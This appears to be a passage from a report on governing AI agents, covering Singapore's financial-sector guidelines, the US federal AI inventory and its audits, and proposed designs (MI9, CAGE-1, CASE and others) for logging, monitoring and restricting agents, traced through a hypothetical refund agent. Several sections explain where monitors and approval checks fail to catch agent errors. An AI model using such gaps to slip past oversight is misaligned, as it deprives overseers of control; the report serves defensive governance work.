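How much a company relies on an agent depends on what its reviewers do. A bank might rate its reliance on an agent as low because a person approves every action. If that person approves everything within seconds, the bank relies on the agent almost completely, and the rating is wrong. The risk rating should therefore take into account evidence about the quality of human review. This would connect risk assessment with human oversight, which companies usually keep in different departments.

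ASIFMA (2026), which represents financial firms in Asia, objected that MAS's draft was too broad and could require full AI governance for internal tools with little impact, such as software that detects anomalies. ASIFMA has an interest in narrower rules because its members would bear the cost, but its objection is fair for detailed reviews and tests. It is weaker for the inventory, because listing a minor tool takes a few minutes and a bank can't know that a tool is minor until somebody has found and examined it. In the final version, MAS made proportionality one of its four key expectations.

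MAS also expects firms to answer for the AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that rents an agent therefore can't refer MAS to the vendor for an explanation. It needs access to the agent's log, which is much easier to negotiate before signing the contract than after an incident.

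Firms should meet the guidelines' expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on capabilities and on controls over the AI life cycle by 7 October 2028. In the 2025 draft, the life-cycle controls included human oversight and monitoring, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). If the final version keeps that arrangement, a bank could assign owners and ratings to its agents a year before MAS expects it to have the controls that would show whether the ratings are right.

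MAS also plans to ask the financial sector in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful. Banks will probably be building their inventories by then. Because banks have long struggled to connect their risk data, it would be prudent for the inventories to have fields for each agent's identity and version from the start.

### The industry's handbook and the safeguards for agents

Banks can build on a toolkit that MAS published in March 2026. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms produced it under a programme called Project MindForge. The toolkit covers agents as well as older kinds of AI and includes a detailed handbook with a supplement, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026).

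An executive version of the handbook sets out 17 considerations, which the law firm Linklaters summarises. Two of them address the retailer's difficulties. The handbook recommends that firms include AI risks in their company-wide risk framework, so that the risk department doesn't keep a vague entry while engineers keep a separate list. It also recommends that firms review each use of AI before and after launch. The consortium's members know how banks work, which makes the advice practical, but they also have to meet whatever standard they describe.

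In July, Lim (2026) reported in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* that MAS was working with the industry on a newer framework that deals with individual actions, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the agent is working. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when a person must step in and what the firm records when the agent makes a consequential decision.

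SAFR therefore links a control, human oversight and the agent log to a single action, which an inventory can't do. In the broken lamp case, the payment system would check that the agent is allowed to pay refunds and then determine whether this one needs human review. If the retailer had required review of any refund on an order with several items, a clerk would have seen the $180 refund before it was paid.

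How much a company records depends on which decisions it considers consequential. If the retailer judged this by amount, it might keep full records only of refunds above $200, and it would then have little record of the lamp refund or the agent's other small overpayments. For an agent that makes many small decisions, the retailer would need at least a brief record of each one.

MAS is also preparing for agents that come from outside the firm. It plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help financial firms establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate, according to *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026). The name recalls the "know your customer" checks that banks make before they open an account. A retailer may need something similar when a customer's agent asks for a refund. The retailer's log would then have to show whom the agent represented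 and whether it had permission to accept the money.

### Following the lamp through Singapore's documents

The table shows how far an investigator could trace the $180 refund if the retailer had adopted both IMDA's framework and the financial sector's documents. Only the framework is meant for companies like the retailer.

| Connection | What Singapore's documents provide | What the retailer would have to add |
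|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner to agent | A unique identity tied to a user, a department or another agent | The name of a person who still holds the job |
| Risk to control | Limits and approvals that depend on the agent's risk | A reference from each control to the risk it addresses |
| Control to human oversight | Points at which a person must approve an action | A reason to stop a refund that is wrong but under $200 |
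| Human oversight to agent log | A record of actions and measures of how people review them | The run number on each reviewer's decision |
| Agent log to risk | A new risk assessment after an anomaly | A way to recognise many small errors as one fault |
| Agent log to business impact | No specific requirement | The run number on the payment and in the accounts |

The investigator would get much further than in the original case, because they could identify the agent, read its steps and see which version of its instructions it was using. IMDA treats its four parts as a cycle, so an anomaly found in monitoring should lead the company to reassess the risk. The reviewer's mark on the lamp refund might then reach the risk register, if somebody recognised one overpayment as an anomaly.

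The trail would probably end at the payment. IMDA tells companies to weigh an agent's risks against its benefits before using it, but doesn't ask them to measure the gains and losses afterwards. Where the case studies mention benefits, they give savings without the cost of errors. Cyber Sierra, for example, reports that its agents cut the work on a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a large financial institution. A finance director would also want to know how long staff spent checking the answers, and what happened when one was wrong.

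## The United States government's inventory of its AI systems

Singapore's framework lists what companies should find out about an agent but doesn't include a form for recording it. The United States government uses a standard form for its own AI. Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory with one row for each use of AI and columns for its purpose, risk, safeguards and expected benefit. Auditors have compared parts of the inventory with what agencies actually run, so it provides good evidence of how a central record can fail.

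### Who reports and what they can leave out

President Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the questions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) applies to all executive agencies except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Independent regulators must report too. The Federal Reserve publishes its *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) as a set of spreadsheets.

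Agencies must list each use from development until the year after they retire it, whether they built the software or bought it. They can leave out national security systems and most research. They can also report 20 common uses of commercial software together, including generating code and managing help desk tickets, by certifying that they have them. Tencent's coding agent and Dayos's ticket agent do this kind of work, so a federal agency could probably run similar agents without listing them individually, unless it classed the use as high-impact.

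### Safeguards for high-impact uses

The rules for riskier uses are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from OMB's director known as M-25-21. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, health or access to government services. M-25-21 lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

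For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the AI before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor the AI's performance and any harm it does
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

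Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the AI. M-25-21 has no procedure for extending the deadline, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

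The impact assessment comes closest to a unified report. This single document must cover the AI's purpose, expected benefit, costs and possible effects on the public, and include comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the AI. The person who accepts the risk must sign it, and M-25-21 encourages agencies to choose someone who is also accountable for the results. At the retailer, the head of customer service would sign a document that compares the savings in staff time with the possible overpayments. But the government's inventory has no field for the costs or the signature.

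### One row against the six links

OMB's form has 32 fields, nine of which apply only to high-impact uses in full operation. The table groups the most relevant fields by link and applies them to an entry from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement". Government Executive (2026) lists it among the VA's high-impact uses. Judging by its name, the tool acts automatically when it detects unusual behaviour, so it resembles an agent in at least that respect.

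| Link | What the form asks | What a reader still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | The agency, the office and a contact email, which the public version may replace with a general address | Who answers for the tool if it acts wrongly |
| Risk | Whether the use is high-impact, and its potential impacts | How likely and how serious each impact is |
| Control | Whether the agency has done tests, an impact assessment and an independent review, and has monitoring and a fail-safe | Which actions the fail-safe would stop |
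| Human oversight | Whether operators have training and people can appeal | How often staff reverse the tool's actions |
| Agent log | Nothing | What the tool did and when |
| Business impact | The expected benefits | The actual benefits, costs and losses |

Most questions about safeguards are multiple choice, so a truthful answer may reveal little. For example, the retailer could answer "yes" to the question about a fail-safe because of its $200 limit, even though that limit did not stop the $180 refund.

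Rows can also contradict each other. Two offices of the Department of Justice listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Both entries can be read against the form:

| Field | What the entries on PATTERN show |
|---|---|
| Agency | Department of Justice, two offices |
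| Output | A prediction of a prisoner's risk of reoffending |
| Personal information | Yes |
| High-impact | "Yes" from one office, "no" from the other |
| Safeguards | No details |

Officials have reportedly used PATTERN to decide who is eligible for early release, so the missing details matter a great deal to prisoners. A reader who saw only one of the rows would have no reason to doubt its risk rating.

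OMB requires a unique identifier for each use, which should make such entries easier to match. But agencies may remove that column from the public version, and some, such as the State Department, don't provide identifiers at all. Brookings had to match entries from different years by agency and name, so it missed any use that an agency had renamed.

### What the 2025 inventory contains

Agencies had to send OMB their 2025 inventories by 22 December and publish them by 28 January 2026. OMB's combined file, published in the spring, lists 3,611 AI uses at 41 agencies, 69% more uses than a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425 without any major change in how much AI it used, mainly because it began to include research and development projects.

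Agencies classed 445 uses, or 12%, as high-impact. The VA accounted for nearly half of these, with 215. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses of any agency, 447, but classed only two as high-impact.

The next table shows what agencies reported about safeguards for the 445 uses. The counts come from the 20 August 2026 build of *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tabulation of OMB's 2025 file.

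| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

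Agencies answered in their own words, and the tabulation groups their answers into these categories. It counts a blank as "not stated" rather than "no", and excludes another 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not.

About 71% of the answers are missing, but this overstates the agencies' neglect because OMB required answers only for high-impact uses in full operation, and some of the 445 were probably still pilots or in development. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. It counted "in progress" as missing, which is reasonable for a system already in operation, but the safeguards weren't due until April, so an agency that hadn't finished them in January wasn't necessarily breaking the rules.

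The inventory doesn't show how many safeguards agencies have waived, because its form has no field for waivers. Agencies publish summaries of their waivers separately. If the "appeal process" field is blank, a reader can't tell from the inventory whether the agency waived the requirement or forgot to answer.

### Missing, merged and duplicate entries

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has found errors in the inventories for years. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that only five of the 20 agencies that reported uses of AI had given comprehensive information on every use. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided wasn't AI.

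The most detailed audit is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The auditors examined the IRS's internal inventory from June 2025, which listed 126 active uses of AI, and interviewed staff about tools that might be missing. They found at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no stated status or stage of development.

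Some tools were missing altogether. The IRS had left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, because the responsible officials didn't know the contractor was using AI. The IRS's criminal investigators had also left out several tools for gathering online information. They knew about the IRS's AI rules but didn't realize they covered tools from contractors. The retailer could similarly miss an agent that a software vendor added to a product a department already used.

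GAO and the IRS disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS had developed a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units then began using it to select returns for ordinary audits. The IRS kept a single entry because the goal was similar. GAO preferred separate entries because the risks, benefits and start dates could differ. GAO's view suits agents better. If the retailer started using its refund agent for warranty claims, a single entry could combine the error rates for both uses, making a high rate on warranty claims hard to notice if the rate on refunds was low.

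The auditors also found tools that did similar work, including at least six from different vendors, used across five business units, that extracted data from paper tax forms. Two units had each built a tool to find possible problems on the same tax form. Officials at one said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other tool sooner. A good inventory can therefore be useful to the people who fill it in, which gives them a reason to keep it accurate.

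The IRS suspended its procedure for checking inventory entries in early 2025 after staff cuts. Officials said they would rather receive a partial entry than none. That is sensible if someone later completes the entry, but the people who would have done so had left. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include improving its checks and measuring what each AI use achieves.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) didn't publish its first inventory until March 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small business programmes. Officials couldn't determine why it hadn't published one earlier, because they lacked documents and the responsible staff had changed.

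### What an agency gains from a lower rating

An agency that decides an AI use isn't high-impact doesn't have to follow the seven practices, stop using the AI if it can't follow them, or fill in nine of the fields on the form. The agency makes this decision itself, although its chief AI officer can overrule the official who proposed it and OMB can ask for the reasons. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around the April deadline, in some cases removing the high-impact label. The timing is a good reason to check these changes, though some may have corrected honest mistakes.

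Whether an AI use counts as high-impact often depends on the words "principal basis". Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had put in the riskier category in 2024, 175 stayed in its successor, the high-impact category, and 32 dropped out, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies explained more than half of these downgrades by saying that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses became high-impact for the first time.

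Two parts of the Department of Homeland Security interpreted the phrase differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that a use wasn't high-impact if the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection classed such uses as high-impact, while noting that the output wasn't the sole basis. Differences between the two would therefore partly reflect how each interprets the rule.

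Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, since it often informs a person who then decides. She thinks asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process would be much easier. That question would leave less room for evasion, but it would also cover many minor tools, as Asian financial firms feared would happen when Singapore's central bank drafted its guidelines.

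Agencies are still applying the phrase to new uses. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for screening applicants, so the advice is right only if recruiters form their own view of the applicants. A recruiter with 500 applications may read only the 20 that the software recommends, in which case the software has in effect rejected the other 480.

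Staff cuts make this more likely. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If reviewers leave and nobody replaces them, the AI can become the principal basis for decisions without any change to the software or its row in the inventory.

FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports a sharper dispute, which the SBA's inspector general described in September 2026. The SBA was testing a model that could flag pandemic loans as fraudulent, but had not listed the pilot in its inventory. Its managers said the use wasn't high-impact. The inspector general disagreed and seems to have the better argument, because fraud detection is on M-25-21's list. However, a properly certified pilot would be exempt from most of the practices.

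At the retailer, compliance rather than customer service should decide how risky the refund agent is. A test with deliberately wrong refunds, like the one suggested for combined assurance, would help compliance judge whether people or the agent really make the decisions.

### A yearly row for software that changes weekly

A row can stay accurate while the system it describes starts to fail. Suppose the retailer files a row for its refund agent in December. In February, the vendor replaces the model, and the agent begins to overpay on orders with several items. The purpose, vendor and $200 limit have not changed, so nobody has to correct the row. The form has no field for the model version, the agent's instructions or its tools. If engineers changed the tools every week, they would make about 50 changes between yearly filings.

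M-25-21 partly addresses this problem by requiring agencies to monitor high-impact uses for changes after deployment. Agencies must also reassess these uses after a significant modification, meaning one that makes earlier evaluations or documents misleading. But someone must first notice that a change is significant, and a reworded instruction may not seem significant.

Frequent updates also depend on staff submitting them. The IRS requires staff to submit a new use as soon as a business unit approves it, but 11 uses took a year or more to reach the inventory. Work on a tool to identify possible insider threats began in November 2022, and the tool first appeared in the inventory in June 2025, by which time an agent could have gone through dozens of versions.

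A yearly row is still useful for facts that change slowly, such as whether a system exists, what it is for, who supplies it and which office runs it. The register of technology suppliers that European banks keep is similar in this respect. The retailer could use such a row as the index to its shared record, with an identifier that leads to the current version and the agent log. Software could then update the facts that change quickly, and staff would only have to confirm the rest.

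### Publishing the rows

Publication lets outsiders check agencies' answers. Brookings could find the conflicting entries on PATTERN because both were public, and journalists could see that agencies had removed high-impact labels. But outsiders can find contradictions much more easily than omissions. GAO found the tools the IRS had left out by reading internal documents and interviewing staff. Of the 126 uses in the IRS's internal inventory, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research, so the public would have seen fewer than half.

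Some secrecy is reasonable, because a suspect who knows which websites the IRS's investigative software searches can avoid those sites. The IRS's investigators worried that listing their tools would reveal too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested giving sensitive uses a brief entry in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed one. OMB lets agencies withhold what the law protects, but they may not withhold information to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. In the 2025 file, agencies declined to give details of only 24 uses.

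Blank fields are a bigger problem than withheld entries. An agency that admits it has no appeal process invites criticism and perhaps a lawsuit, but if it leaves the field empty, it is one of hundreds of similar cases. Friedler noticed that the VA described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. The public can't tell whether the VA is taking the same care as before and just publishing less about it.

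Outsiders also can't assume that the evidence behind a row will still exist if they ask for it later. In August 2026, the National Archives advised that using AI doesn't automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). It set out when agencies should preserve AI-related material and acknowledged that no single approach suits every case. Keeping every draft that a chatbot writes would be impractical, but there is a stronger case for keeping the log of an agent that makes or refuses payments.

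A company has less reason than a government to publish its rows, because its customers can usually go elsewhere and its competitors would read them too. It can still give the full rows to its auditors and a shorter version to its customers. The retailer could count every unanswered question about a safeguard as a "no" in its reports to directors, so that the head of customer service would gain nothing by leaving the field empty.

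## Research designs that tie agent logs to risks and controls

The US government's form has no question about what an AI system did, so an investigator would have to use the agent log. Software can write this log automatically, but a plain log doesn't show which risk an action carries or which control should have caught a mistake. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several ways to add those links. Most of the proposals are untested, and the best figures for any of them come from invented scenarios.

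### How a log follows one task

A log should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct what the agent did. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) calls for at least four kinds of record: changes in the agent's state (such as "active" or "completed"), its actions, its decisions and escalations, and its exchanges with people. In the paper's example, an email agent needs approval once it has written an email. An AI model reads the earlier log entries, finds one for the finished email and concludes that it is time to ask for approval. If that entry were missing, the agent might never ask, so this log is part of the control as well as a record of it.

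A busy agent's log mixes entries from many tasks. Engineers separate them by tracing, which gives every step of a task the same task number. Each step, called a span, also has its own number and the number of the step that started it. When the refund agent calls the payment system, it can pass the task number along with the request. An engineer can then follow the task from one system into another, as the software company Arthur explains.

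The retailer's run number could serve as the task number. If an outside bank won't store it, the agent log can store the bank's transaction number instead, because a link in either direction is enough. A customer who writes again the next day may start a new task, so the log also needs a conversation number that groups the two tasks. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires a conversation number for its display of agent sessions.

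### The lamp payment in OpenTelemetry's format

Tracing works across systems only if they use the same names for the same data. The *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions practical guide* from OpenObserve, another monitoring company, describes two engineers who record the same call to an AI model, one under "model" and the other under "llm_model_name". A dashboard could not combine the two records without extra work.

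OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, including some for AI agents. The table compares the call that paid $180 for a $40 lamp with the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* as of spring 2026.

| Part of the record | Entry for the lamp payment | Standard field? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Run 20817, conversation 5530 | Yes |
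| Agent identity | Refund agent, version 14 | Yes |
| Permission | May pay refunds of up to $200 without approval, under version 3 of the refund policy | No |
| Inputs | Order number, $180, "arrived broken" | Optional |
| Approval | Not required, because the amount is under $200 | No |
| Result | Payment accepted, transaction 99142, no error | Error type yes, content optional |

The retailer can add its own fields for permission and approval. When an action needs no approval, it should write "not required" in the approval field, since an empty field could also mean that the agent skipped a required approval.

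OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. If the two differ, or the answering model changes from one day to the next, the retailer has a simple warning that the vendor may have replaced the model. Nobody covered that risk in the retailer's assurance map. The warning works only if the vendor reports the model's exact version.

Even a complete record of this payment looks correct. To detect the overpayment, the retailer would have to calculate the amount the customer was due without relying on the agent, and add it to the record.

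The format is also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. One release renamed the AI provider field, so an analyst who searched for the new name would miss older entries. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and that they still had no official release there by 21 August. A company can use the conventions now, but it should store the format version with each log.

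### How MI9 adds a risk tier to an event

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, extend OpenTelemetry's format with information about risk. Most of them worked on model risk at Barclays, the British bank, though the paper gives their own views. MI9 is a layer of software that watches agents while they work and can restrict them. It sorts events into three kinds:

- Cognitive events concern the agent's reasoning and memory, such as setting a goal or starting a plan.
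- Action events affect other systems, such as calling a tool.
- Coordination events involve other agents or people, such as passing a case to a human.

Suppose the refund agent calls the payment tool and its software reports the call. An adapter translates this report into MI9's standard event for a tool call, which also includes the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policy context (the rules that apply). MI9 then passes the event to the modules that check permissions, sequences of steps and unusual behaviour.

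The risk tier comes from a score called the Agency-Risk Index. A company rates the agent from 0 to 3 on 12 criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity:

ARI = (1/3) × the sum, over the three dimensions, of (the dimension's four scores added together ÷ 12)

This is the same as adding all 12 scores and dividing by 36. A plausible rating of the refund agent might look like this:

| Dimension | Scores | Total |
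|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Planning 2, goals 0, use of tools 1, authority to decide 2 | 5 |
| Adaptability | Strategy 0, learning 0, response to surroundings 1, response to people 1 | 2 |
| Continuity | Memory 1, continuity between sessions 1, tracking of tasks 1, accumulated knowledge 0 | 3 |

The total of 10 gives an index of 0.28, which puts the agent in the second-lowest of four tiers. The lowest tier ends at 0.25, or nine points, so if a rater gave one point less, the agent would drop to that tier and probably be monitored less.

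The index measures how freely an agent acts, but not how much damage it can do. If the retailer raised the limit from $200 to $200,000, the agent would still be deciding within set limits and could keep the same score. In MI9, business impact is a separate factor in choosing how to respond to a violation. A company that used only the index as its risk rating would miss that impact.

### What MI9 would do about a payment

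MI9 can check the order of events as well as single events. In one example, an agent requests a bank transfer and MI9 waits for a manager's approval. If none arrives within 60 seconds, it reports a violation. This check connects a control, a human decision and a log entry. The payment system must also hold the money until the approval arrives. Otherwise, MI9 would detect the missing approval a minute after the transfer. The short deadline could encourage managers to approve requests without reading them.

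Another module compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern for the same goal. It might flag the refund agent if it stopped reading the returns policy. It would be less likely to detect the lamp error, because the agent uses the same tools in the same order whether it pays $40 or $180. If the agent had overpaid since its launch, overpaying would also be part of the usual pattern.

When MI9 finds a problem, it can watch the agent more closely, let it finish its current task but start no new plans, take away some of its tools, or move it to a simulated environment. Wang and colleagues prefer these steps to switching an agent off, because a sudden stop could leave work half done. The retailer could take away the payment tool and let the agent keep drafting refunds for clerks to pay.

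### MI9's results in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios. They compared it with two existing monitoring tools, OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, each combined with software that enforces policies.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Types of risk detected | 94.41% | 84.44% | 60.46% |
| Detections that came with a full causal chain | 82.2% | 44.8% | 34.8% |
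| Attempts blocked while the agent was working | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

OpenTelemetry already detected 94% of violations, so MI9 improved on it by only 5.83 percentage points by these figures (5.55 in the paper's text). The difference in blocking was larger, but even MI9 blocked only 58% of attempts. For a refund, an alert after the money has gone is much less useful than a block.

Versions of Google's Gemini wrote the test scenarios, produced the governance logs and judged the results. The scenarios contained the cognitive events that MI9 looks for, which the two rival tools couldn't access. The test therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that when violations leave signs in an agent's plans or goals, a system that can read those signs will find more of them. It doesn't show how often real agents leave such signs.

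Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs validation in live systems. They also point out that some agent software exposes its plans and memory, while other software mainly exposes its actions. A retailer that rents its agent might see only the actions, which would make MI9 much weaker.

### From a capability to its controls

A risk tier applies to the whole agent, so it doesn't identify what could go wrong with a particular payment. The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, to which IMDA refers companies for controls, is more specific. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) trace risks to three sources: the agent's parts, such as its model and tools; the design of the system around it; and its capabilities, meaning what it can do on its own. Their draft register contains 46 risks and 88 controls.

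The refund agent has the capability "Business Transactions". Its chain runs as follows:

| Link | Entry in the framework |
|---|---|
| Capability | The agent can exchange money, services or commitments with outsiders |
| Failure | The agent makes a mistake, an attacker manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions |
| Risk | RISK-032: the agent carries out a transaction outside its approval thresholds, role or limits |
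| Harm | Financial losses or contracts that nobody properly approved |
| Controls | A user confirms each transaction (CTRL-0056). Someone confirms it through a separate channel if there are signs of danger (CTRL-0057). The agent only proposes transactions, and a separate system carries them out (CTRL-0058) |

If the retailer stored these numbers with each payment, an analyst could list every payment that RISK-032 applied to and see which of the three controls had operated. The analyst would then be able to link the agent log to the risk register without matching descriptions by hand.

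The lamp refund doesn't quite fit RISK-032, because $180 was within the agent's limit. The retailer would need to add its own entry for payments that are permitted but too high. CTRL-0058 could still catch the error if the separate system worked out the price of the broken item itself, but if it only checked the $200 limit, it would approve the refund like every other check.

Companies then rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and set a minimum for each. In one example, a hypothetical research agent has 38 applicable risks. Ten of them meet the minimums and lead to 17 controls. The minimums keep the list short, but they can exclude small losses that happen often. A single $140 overpayment might rate only 1 for impact, however likely it is, so the retailer should rate the year's total of $56,000 instead.

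Two of the ten risks listed in the research agent example, RISK-053 and RISK-054, are missing from the register, which ends at RISK-046. The numbering probably changed. This could easily happen in a company too, so software should check that every risk number in the log still exists in the register.

### Minimum evidence and readiness

Roopam Sure, an independent researcher, published two proposals in the summer of 2026 that focus on proof. One of them, *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), sets out the minimum evidence a company should keep for seven areas of AI governance. For an agent's actions, this means its identity, planned steps, tool calls, inputs and outputs, approvals, results, exceptions and any later correction. For each policy decision, the company should also keep the policy's version and the facts considered in the decision. These records would fill the gaps for permission and approval in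 OpenTelemetry's format.

AGL-1 also includes "business outcome linkage" in its minimum evidence, which few other designs do, but it doesn't specify which field should make the link or how to calculate the outcome. Its timetable leaves the dashboards that connect agents with business outcomes until after the first 180 days. The retailer would still need to store the run number on the payment from the start, or it might never be able to match the first six months of refunds to their costs.

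The companion proposal, *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), helps a company decide whether an agent is ready for use. It rates 12 dimensions, including authority, tool safety and business fitness, from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (enforced, monitored and replayable). High-risk dimensions should reach at least 3, which means that software enforces the control. A separate scale describes how much an agent may do, from sandbox experiments (level 0) to entire approved workflows (level 4). The refund agent would be at level 3 because it carries out limited actions by itself.

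Sure argues that logs alone don't provide control, since they may only prove that something bad happened. CAGE-1 therefore requires proof that a check happened before the action took effect. In its main example, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment to a supplier, but company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The system holds the payment and writes a receipt recording the requester's authority, the policy version, the failed condition and a replay number. Once a finance approver signs, the system reruns the same request, allows it and writes a new receipt that refers to the first.

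This is a good model for large payments, where the main danger is that the agent lacks authority. In the lamp case, the receipt would correctly prove that the agent had authority to pay $180, but the retailer would have to add a condition that the amount matches the damaged item.

The scale also fits some dimensions badly. Software can enforce a payment limit but not "business fitness", which covers whether the agent produces measurable value without unmanaged risk. In the finance example, this dimension scores 3 with or without CAGE-1's controls, and no figure for costs or savings supports the score.

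### Autonomy that shrinks as errors add up

CAGE-1 helps a company decide how much an agent may do before it starts work. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, would keep adjusting that decision while the agent works. They borrow the idea of an error budget from the engineers who keep large websites running. The company sets a target for the share of decisions that must be right, known as the service-level objective (SLO), and calculates how many errors this allows:

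B = (1 − SLO) × N

Here B is the error allowance and N is the number of decisions. A second formula sets the agent's autonomy at time t:

a(t) = g(B remaining at t)

Under CASE, the company can choose any rule for the function g, as long as autonomy never rises as the remaining allowance falls.

Suppose the retailer expects 40,000 refunds a year and wants 99.5% of them to be right. The allowance is (1 − 0.995) × 40,000, or 200 wrong refunds. At $140 each, these would cost $28,000. The retailer might choose this rule:

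| Allowance left | What the agent may pay without approval |
|---|---|
| More than 100 errors | Refunds of up to $200 |
| 1 to 100 errors | Refunds of up to $50 |
| None | Nothing |

If the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, it uses up half the allowance after 10,000 refunds, about three months into the year. From then on, a clerk would have to approve the $180 refund for the lamp. Of the designs discussed here, only CASE's rule would tighten control over the lamp refunds in response to errors without requiring anyone to find the cause first.

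The rule works only if the retailer finds the errors. If its checks caught only one in five wrong refunds, it would count 80 errors instead of 400, and the agent would keep its full autonomy all year. Like the override rate, the error count depends on how carefully people review the agent's work, so it also needs an independent check.

Stricter limits could also make the count less reliable. When more refunds need approval, clerks have less time for each one and may miss more errors. The allowance would then seem to last longer even though the agent had not improved. CASE also recommends showing the allowance by type of violation, which would keep leaked addresses separate from overpayments.

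### Which designs companies have tested

None of these proposals comes with results from a controlled test in a working company.

| Design | What it links to the agent log | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| MI9 | Risk tier, policies and responses | Simulation with 1,033 invented scenarios |
| Agentic Risk and Capability Framework | Sources of risk, harms and controls | Two hypothetical examples |
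| AGL-1 | Policies, approvals and business outcomes | None; it is a reference model |
| CAGE-1 | Authority, approvals and readiness | Illustrative cases |
| CASE | Error rate and autonomy | The experience of those who wrote it, and three studies of public documents |

CASE comes closest to practice. Telukunta and colleagues say they based its controls on their experience running agents in very large companies. They say this experience shows "feasibility, not generality", and they give no figures from it.

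Their three studies support the need for something like CASE, but don't test the rule about autonomy. In one, 82% of 62 publicly documented agent failures involved more than one layer of control. In another, all 35 company deployments fell in the lowest maturity band, partly because a company scored zero for any control it had not described publicly.

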